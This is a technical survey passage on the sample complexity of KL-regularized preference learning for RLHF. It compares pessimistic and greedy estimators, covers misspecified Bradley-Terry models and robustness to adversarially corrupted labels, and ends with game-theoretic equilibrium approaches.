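$$J_\beta(\pi_\beta^\star)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)=\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi'}\big(\hat r(x,y)-r^\star(x,y)\big)\Big],$$

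where $\pi'$ is the optimal policy for a reward somewhere between $\hat r$ and $r^\star$. The loss depends on the *square* of the reward error, because near the optimum any first-order gain in reward is cancelled by the change in the KL penalty. With two responses and $\beta=1$, an error of 0.1 in their reward gap costs at most 0.00125. The variance also ignores constant shifts in reward, which comparisons cannot reveal.

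Squared errors shrink like $1/n$, so reaching a loss of $\varepsilon$ should take about $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. But the variance is taken under $\pi'$, which the data may not cover. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* needed coverage of only one policy but obtained the slower rate. A later analysis reached the faster rate but required the data to cover every policy.

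Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits under Single-Policy Concentrability*, obtain the faster rate with coverage of $\pi^\star_\beta$ alone. They study observed rewards first and extend the result to Bradley-Terry comparisons. Their algorithm, KL-PCB, fits a reward by least squares, subtracts a margin from the estimate for every response, and returns the optimal KL-regularized policy for the reduced reward. The margin is $b\,D(x,y)$, where $b$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and

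$$D^2(x,y)=\sup_{f,g\in\mathcal F}\frac{\big(f(x,y)-g(x,y)\big)^2}{\mathbb E_{x',\,y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(f(x',y')-g(x',y'))^2\big]}.$$

This ratio is large if two reward functions in the class $\mathcal F$ can agree on typical responses but differ on $y$. Computing it for a neural network requires the same non-convex search as FREEHAND's inner minimum.

Pessimism solves the problem of $\pi'$. With high probability the reduced reward lies below the true one, so the error $e=r^\star-\hat r$ is never negative. Now move gradually from $r^\star$ towards $\hat r$. The optimal policy shifts probability away from responses with large $e$, so the average of $e^2$ can only fall. It is therefore largest under $\pi^\star_\beta$, where the path begins, and

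$$J_\beta(\pi_\beta^\star)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb E_{\pi^\star_\beta}[e^2]\;\le\;\frac{2b^2}{\beta}\,D^2_\star,\qquad D_\star^2=\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi^\star_\beta}\big[D^2(x,y)\big].$$

Zhao and colleagues also prove that about $1/\varepsilon$ samples are necessary, up to logarithmic factors. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) gives the other factors. Its upper bound on the loss is of order $D_\star^2\log N/(\beta n)$ for a class of size $N$, and its lower bound replaces $D_\star^2$ with the probability-ratio coefficient of $\pi^\star_\beta$. The two bounds depend on $n$ and $\beta$ in the same way, but their coverage terms do not always match.

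### The same rate without pessimism

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) obtains the $1/\varepsilon$ rate without a margin. Its algorithm fits the reward by maximum likelihood and returns the optimal KL-regularized policy for that estimate, as the standard pipeline does. The paper calls this greedy sampling because the algorithm ignores uncertainty in the estimate, but the policy is still random and stays near the reference.

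The ratio bound makes this possible. The policy $\pi'$ is optimal for some reward in the permitted range, so it gives no response more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times its reference probability. If the data cover the reference policy, they automatically cover every policy the algorithm could return, at the cost of that factor. For rewards between 0 and 1, Theorem 4 of Wu and colleagues requires

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{6\,e^{2/\beta+1}}{\beta}\cdot\frac{C\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

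where $C$ measures how well the data cover pairs of responses drawn from the reference, and equals 1 when the data consist of such pairs. With a million candidate rewards, $\delta=0.05$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $C=1$, this is about 200,000 comparisons for $\beta=1$ and 130 trillion for $\beta=0.1$.

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. The variance formula reduces it from two factors of $e^{1/\beta}$ to one, because the variance of the error under $\pi'$ is at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times its variance under the reference policy.

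A small example shows that this last factor cannot be removed in general. Suppose every response has true reward 0, and the only other candidate reward gives 1 to a single rare response with reference probability $e^{-1/\beta}$. For $\beta=0.1$, that is one in 22,000. In a dataset of 11,000 comparisons, the rare response appears exactly once with probability 37%, and the labeller prefers it in half of those cases, or about 18% of datasets. The wrong candidate then fits better, and the learned policy gives the rare response half the time. Its regularized objective is 0.43 below the optimum, entirely because of the KL penalty. Avoiding this error requires many more than $e^{1/\beta}$ comparisons.

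The mechanism is the same as in the earlier four-action example, where a single misleading label made the greedy policy fail. KL-PCB would subtract a large margin from the rare response's estimated reward and stay almost exactly at the reference policy. The coefficient $D_\star^2$ equals 1 in this example however small $\beta$ is, so KL-PCB's bound contains $1/\beta$ but no exponential.

Wu and colleagues did not test this regime in their experiments. They simulated online learning with six responses and $\beta=1$, where no ratio exceeds 2.7. Greedy sampling performed nearly as well as optimistic methods, with slightly higher regret as the rounds went on.

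### When beta has to shrink

The three results sound contradictory, since one calls the KL penalty too weak and another finds it sufficient without pessimism. They measure different things.

| | Huang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | True reward | KL-regularized reward | KL-regularized reward |
| Compared with | Any target policy | Regularized optimum | Regularized optimum |
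| Data must cover | The target | The regularized optimum | The reference policy |
| Pessimism | Chi-squared penalty | Margin on each response | None |
| Samples for error $\varepsilon$ | Order $1/\varepsilon^2$ | Order $1/\varepsilon$ for fixed $\beta$ | Order $1/\varepsilon$ for fixed $\beta$ |
| Dependence on $\beta$ | Tuned to the data | $1/\beta$ | $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$ |

To compare them, convert the regularized results into statements about true reward. Let the target $\pi$ have a KL divergence of $K$ from the reference. Since $\pi$ cannot beat the regularized optimum on $J_\beta$,

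$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\beta K+\big[J_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The total stays within $\varepsilon$ if each term is at most $\varepsilon/2$, which requires $\beta=\varepsilon/(2K)$. For rewards between 0 and 1, with $K=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this gives $\beta=0.01$.

The bound of Wu and colleagues then contains $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$, and even the reduced factor $e^{100}$ is too large for the bound to be useful. With greedy sampling, $\beta$ can decrease only about as fast as $1/\log n$, which leaves a bias of order $K/\log n$ in the true reward. In the example of Huang and colleagues, DPO fails at the same scale. The two papers therefore agree that the KL penalty replaces pessimism when $R/\beta$ is small compared with $\log n$, but not when $\beta$ is much smaller than $R/\log n$.

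Substituting $\beta=\varepsilon/(2K)$ into Zhao and colleagues' $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ rate gives a multiple of $K/\varepsilon^2$, which is still polynomial but loses the fast rate. The lower-bound coverage can also worsen, because as $\beta$ shrinks, $\pi^\star_\beta$ moves towards the response with the highest true reward, however rare it is. In the four-response example with $n=10{,}000$ and $\beta=0.05$, the regularized optimum gives $a_1$ 69% of the time and has a coverage coefficient of about 9,500, compared with 2 for the target $a_0$.

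KL-PCB still keeps a guarantee relative to $a_0$. Because its reduced reward lies below the truth, the usual argument for lower bounds gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2b\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[D(x,y)]+\beta K$$

for any target $\pi$. This holds for every $\beta$ and falls like $1/\sqrt n$ once $\beta K$ is small enough. Greedy sampling has no such fallback.

*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reverses the two arguments of the KL divergence, so the penalty averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the learned policy's. It again uses pessimism to reach the $1/\varepsilon$ rate. Its lower bounds show that the rate returns to $1/\varepsilon^2$ when regularization is weak, as it does for the ordinary KL penalty.

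Typical settings for language models are far outside the range where the ratio bound helps. Huang and colleagues treat $\beta=0.05$ as standard for DPO, and with that value a reward range of only 1 gives a factor of 485 million. If such training works without pessimism, short training or the way networks generalize is a more likely cause than the KL penalty's effect on coverage.

### When only the top response matters

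*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026; not the Kang who proposed APPO) offers another explanation for the success of the plain estimate. Users of a reward model often need only its top-ranked response, for example to choose among outputs. The paper therefore studies the suboptimality of the greedy policy, which it calls "temperature-zero regret". A reward model can rank the best response first long before its KL-regularized policy has all the probabilities right.

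For comparisons drawn from the reference policy, Kang proves that this expected loss is at most of order $e^{-cn}$ for some $c>0$, so about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons are enough. The proof assumes that the reward class contains the true reward, is compact, and has a uniform margin, meaning that under every reward in the class, the best response to almost every prompt beats all others by at least some fixed amount. A reward with the wrong best response then predicts preferences worse than the true reward by at least a fixed amount on average, so the chance that it still fits $n$ comparisons best falls exponentially in $n$.

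The margin is a strong assumption for text because changing a comma in the best answer usually gives another that is nearly as good. The condition must also hold for every candidate reward as well as the true one. Kang suggests reading the margin as a separation between the candidate responses people would distinguish. That is reasonable for a short list of candidates, but the theorem takes the maximum over everything the reference policy can produce.

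The constant $c$ in the rate also depends on coverage, and the theorem gives no value for it. Suppose two candidate rewards differ only in whether a response with reference probability $1/22{,}000$ is the best or the worst. The data cannot distinguish them until that response appears, and the probability that it is absent from all $n$ comparisons is about $e^{-n/11{,}000}$. It takes about 51,000 comparisons to bring this probability below 1%. Chen and Tan's exponential bound for linear rewards also depends on coverage, but makes the dependence explicit through the hardness $H$.

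## When the preference model is wrong

Every guarantee so far assumes that labellers answer honestly and that their choices come from a single reward passed through a known link function. If either assumption is false, maximum likelihood still converges, but to the reward whose predicted preferences are closest in KL divergence to the recorded ones. The confidence set shrinks around that reward and eventually excludes the true one.

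### Confidence in the wrong reward

Suppose one prompt has a reference response R with reward 0 and three other responses. Labellers compare A with R, B with R, and C with B, equally often, and a software fault reverses a random 10% of the labels. With unlimited data, fitting the Bradley-Terry model gives these estimates:

| Response | Compared with | True reward | Honest win rate | Recorded win rate | Estimated reward |
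|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | R | 4.0 | 98.2% | 88.6% | 2.05 |
| B | R | 1.5 | 81.8% | 75.4% | 1.12 |
| C | B | 3.0 | 81.8% | 75.4% | 2.24 |

The reversals shrink large gaps more than small ones, because no recorded win rate can exceed 90%. The estimate of C is the sum of two moderate gaps, so it is higher than the estimate of A, which comes from a single large gap. With R as the reference, the pessimistic rule picks C and loses 1 per prompt. At 10,000 comparisons per pair, a likelihood set with a slack of 3 puts C ahead of A by between 0.08 and 0.31, although C is actually 1 behind. On average, the true rewards drop out of this set after about 21 comparisons per pair.

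The reward class contains the true reward function here, so realizability holds, but the assumed link function is wrong. The true link is $0.1+0.8\,\sigma(z)$. If developers know the reversal rate, they can fit with this link instead, and the earlier guarantees hold with $\kappa$ 25% larger.

If they don't know the link, they can estimate it. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) fits the scores and the link together, using isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting function that never decreases. Estimating the link avoids the false assumption but loses some information. If the link can be any increasing function, the comparisons in the example imply only that A beats R by more than B does, and that C is as far above B as B is above R. Finding out whether A or C is better would take a direct comparison. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) doesn't use a link function in preference-based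 reinforcement learning, and notes that the performance loss from a wrong Bradley-Terry model could be non-negligible.

### Labels that an attacker chooses

Adversarial corruption is more severe than random errors. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can inspect the whole dataset and then alter up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it, including the trajectories. Its algorithms estimate a linear reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, which maximizes the likelihood over the best-fitting fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the comparisons. In practice, the estimator alternates between fitting the reward and dropping the comparisons that fit worst.

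Trimming can make the estimate worse when no labels are reversed. Suppose one pair has a true gap of 2. If a random 10% of the labels are reversed, the ordinary estimate converges to 1.42, and trimming 10% moves it to 2.13. If no labels are reversed, trimming 10% gives 3.83, because it discards most of the labels that favor the worse response, and the frequency of those labels indicates the size of the gap.

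When the data don't cover every direction, Mandal and colleagues also widen the confidence set. They keep every reward whose *average* log-likelihood is within

$$\zeta=6\varepsilon H\sqrt d+\frac{2d}{N}\log\frac{HN}{\delta}$$

of the trimmed estimate's. The second term shrinks with the number of comparisons $N$, as before, but the first does not. Reversing a label changes a reward's log-likelihood by exactly the gap which that reward assigns to the pair, so an attacker who controls $\varepsilon N$ labels can shift the total by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon N$. With one step, 100 features and 1% corruption, the first term is 0.6. A reward that rates all responses equally has an average log-likelihood of −0.69, so the set excludes it only if the fitted reward predicts the recorded labels almost perfectly.

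A slack of order $\varepsilon$ permits a squared error of order $\varepsilon$ in the reward gaps, and so a suboptimality of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, however large $N$ is. Some of this loss is unavoidable if coverage is measured by the norm from pessimistic MLE. Suppose the target policy differs from the reference on 10% of prompts, by one unit of one feature, and only 1% of comparisons inform that feature. The norm is then $0.1/\sqrt{0.01}=1$, which looks like good coverage. But an attacker who controls 1% of the data can rewrite all of those comparisons, and then no algorithm can tell whether the target is better or worse than the reference on the prompts where they differ.

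Mandal and colleagues prove three bounds on the error that remains:

- If the data cover every direction, the error is of order $\varepsilon\exp(\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)})$, which they write as $\varepsilon^{1-o(1)}$.
- If the data cover the target policy, as measured by a relative condition number, it is of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$.
- Under a different condition on the target's average features, it is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

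With 1% corruption, and ignoring all other factors, the near-linear rate gives 0.086, the fourth root 0.32 and the square root 0.1. The near-linear rate is therefore only slightly better than the square root unless corruption is much rarer. The fourth root comes from how the algorithm searches the confidence set for the worst reward. It uses gradient descent, but its planning routine returns only approximate values, and estimating gradients from these values magnifies their errors. If the routine also returns the policy's average features, the algorithm gets the gradient directly and recovers the square root.

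*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* argues that these bounds are either suboptimal or rest on proofs with gaps. It considers only attacks on labels, but it also studies labellers who protect their privacy by reversing their own answers at a known rate. It finds that corruption does more damage after this reversal than before it, because a learner who corrects for a reversal rate $c$ has to multiply every label's effect by $1/(1-2c)$. With $c=25\%$, each label an attacker plants after the reversal has twice the effect.

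### Reweighting suspicious comparisons

A learner can keep all the comparisons and limit how much each one affects the fit. *SquareχPO* (2025) does this for $\chi$PO with a bounded loss, and obtains guarantees under corrupted labels.

*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a noise term $\xi_i^\star$ to the reward gap of each comparison. If the true gap is 2 and a labeller's preferences are exactly reversed, the noise is −4. The paper's method, DPO-COV, estimates the noise along with the policy and penalizes it by $\lambda|\xi_i|$. It also includes RPO's imitation term and a penalty on response length.

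The best noise estimate has a closed form. If the fitted gap in favour of the recorded winner is below $\log(1/\lambda-1)$, the estimate is the amount needed to raise the gap to that level; otherwise it is zero. This caps the magnitude of the loss's slope at $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.7$, the slope for a comparison that strongly contradicts the model has magnitude 0.7, whereas in DPO it can approach 1.

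The theorem bounds the suboptimality by

$$\frac{(G^2+1)(3+e^R)}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{\|\xi^\star\|_1+5\log\frac{\mathcal N}{\delta}},$$

where $G$ measures coverage, rewards lie between 0 and $R$, $\mathcal N$ is the size of a cover of the reward class, and $\|\xi^\star\|_1$ is the total size of the noise. The error falls at nearly the clean-data rate if the total noise grows no faster than $\log N$. For 100,000 comparisons, that means roughly a dozen corrupted ones. If a fixed share of comparisons is corrupted, the bound levels off at a constant. With $G=R=1$ and noise of size 1 in 1% of comparisons, that constant is 1.14, more than the entire range of rewards.

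The theorem also requires $\lambda\ge\sigma(R)$, which makes the closed form set every noise estimate to zero. It therefore shows that RPO's loss with a length penalty tolerates a little corruption, but not whether estimating the noise helps. In the experiments $\lambda$ was 0.7. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an existing preference dataset and measured length-corrected win rates against a GPT-4 model. DPO-COV reached 7.6%, noise estimation alone 7.0%, DPO 6.3% and pessimism alone 5.5%. They give no error bars for these small differences, and the true share of bad labels in the dataset is unknown.

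### Preferences without a reward

The Bradley-Terry model can also be wrong when every labeller answers honestly. Suppose a third of labellers rank three responses X, Y, Z, a third rank them Y, Z, X, and a third rank them Z, X, Y. Each labeller is consistent, but across all labellers X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each in two thirds of comparisons. No reward can reproduce this cycle, because it would have to rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X.

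The fit depends on which pairs the dataset contains. If all three pairs appear equally often, maximum likelihood rates the responses equally. If labellers compared only X with Y and Y with Z, the fit puts X above Z by 1.39 and predicts that X beats Z 80% of the time. Z in fact wins 67% of the time, but this error can't be detected from the dataset because it contains no comparisons of X with Z.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines which preference distributions a Bradley-Terry model can represent. In such a model, the log-odds of every pair equal a difference of scores, so the log-odds around any three responses must sum to zero, but in the cycle they sum to 2.08. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies how DPO degrades when no such scores exist. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves consistency results that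 hold even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, with extra terms for the approximation error, but it still assumes that a single scoring function ranks all responses.

An alternative is to drop the reward and work with win rates. Write $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ for the probability that a labeller prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. An equilibrium policy $\pi^\star$ satisfies

$$P(\pi^\star\succ\pi')\ge\tfrac12\quad\text{for every rival }\pi'.$$

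Such a policy always exists when there are finitely many responses, by von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games. In the cycle, it gives each response a third of the time, and every rival wins exactly half of the comparisons against it. Any policy that always gives the same response loses to some rival two thirds of the time.

### Why rivals need coverage too

When preferences come from a reward, a pessimistic method needs data only about the target policy, because its guarantee compares the learned policy with that target alone. An equilibrium guarantee must hold against every rival, including responses that nobody compared. Suppose labellers compared only A with B, and A always won. The equilibrium is to always give A if A also always beats C, but to always give C if C always beats both A and B. The data are the same in both cases, so any policy loses at least three quarters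 of its comparisons to some rival in at least one of them.

The proof for pessimistic algorithms fails at the same place. It bounds the loss by the error in the lower bound on $\pi^\star$'s payoff against the rival for which that bound is lowest. That rival could be any policy, including one absent from the data. Offline learning in games therefore assumes unilateral coverage, which means that the data cover $\pi^\star$ against itself and against every possible deviation by one player. Cui and Du showed in 2022 that offline two-player zero-sum games need this condition in general. It is weaker than covering all pairs. With 1,000 responses and an equilibrium that always gives the same one, it requires covering 999 of the 499,500 pairs of different responses.

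### KL-regularized games without pessimism

Ye and colleagues applied pessimism to such games in 2024, with a KL penalty for each player, and obtained an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, reach $1/n$ without it. Their algorithm fits the payoff of each pair of responses by least squares and returns the equilibrium of the estimated game. They measure the duality gap, the total amount the two players could gain by each switching to a best response, with the KL penalties included. With a penalty weight of $\beta$, the gap is at most of order

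$$\Big(\frac1\beta+\frac1{\beta^3}\Big)\frac{C_{\mathrm{uni}}\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$ measures unilateral coverage and $\mathcal G$ is the class of payoff functions.

The rate is fast because, near the equilibrium, the duality gap grows with the square of the distance between the learned policies and the equilibrium ones. That distance is at most $2/\beta$ times the payoff error, averaged over the equilibrium policy and maximized over the other player's response. Any error in how the learned policies do against each other cancels, because one player's gain is the other's loss, so the data need not cover the learned policies.

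The result covers preference feedback, because Zhang and colleagues assume that each record contains the payoff plus noise, and the payoff can be a win rate. If a label is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, its mean is twice the win rate minus 1, and its noise is within their limit. The bound needs no link function and contains no $\kappa$.

This does not clearly make pessimism unnecessary. Unilateral coverage requires data on every response against the equilibrium, whereas the main advantage of pessimism was that it did not need data on bad responses. If a single reward explains the preferences, a pessimistic algorithm keeps that advantage, while one rare response can make $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$ enormous.

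As with a single reward, the fast rate is lost when $\beta$ has to shrink. Reducing the unregularized gap to $\epsilon$ requires a $\beta$ of order $\epsilon/K$, where $K$ is the largest KL divergence among the relevant rival policies. The bound then requires on the order of $K^3/\epsilon^4$ comparisons, which is worse than the usual $1/\epsilon^2$.

Finding the exact equilibrium can take a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues also analyse self-play, in which two policies start at the reference and repeatedly adjust to each other. After $T$ rounds, self-play adds an error of order $1/(\beta\sqrt T)$. With the constants in their proof and $\beta=1$, getting this error below 0.1 takes about 58,000 rounds.

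*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) extends the $1/n$ rate to $m$ players whose interests need not be opposed. Its coverage condition replaces the unknown equilibrium with the known reference policy, so the data must cover every deviation by one player while the others follow the reference. As with greedy sampling for a single reward, the bound then contains an exponential factor, here $e^{m/\beta}$.

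Nash equilibria of these games are hard to compute, so Chen and Zhang also give an efficient algorithm for coarse correlated equilibria, in which the players may coordinate and none gains by opting out in advance. The rate slows to $1/\sqrt n$, since first-order errors cancel only when players act independently. Both results assume the dataset records every player's noisy payoff, so they don't apply to comparison data.

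Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) keep the confidence sets for comparisons between trajectories with several players in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*. Each player has a separate linear reward and labels every pair of trajectories, and an attacker alters a share $\varepsilon$ of the data. The algorithm values a joint policy pessimistically and each player's best deviation optimistically, then picks the policy with the smallest estimated incentive to deviate. The remaining error is nearly linear in $\varepsilon$ if the data cover every direction and of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ under unilateral coverage, as for a single learner. The versions that find Nash equilibria are computationally intractable, but their algorithm for coarse correlated equilibria runs in quasi-polynomial time with the same $\sqrt\varepsilon$ error.
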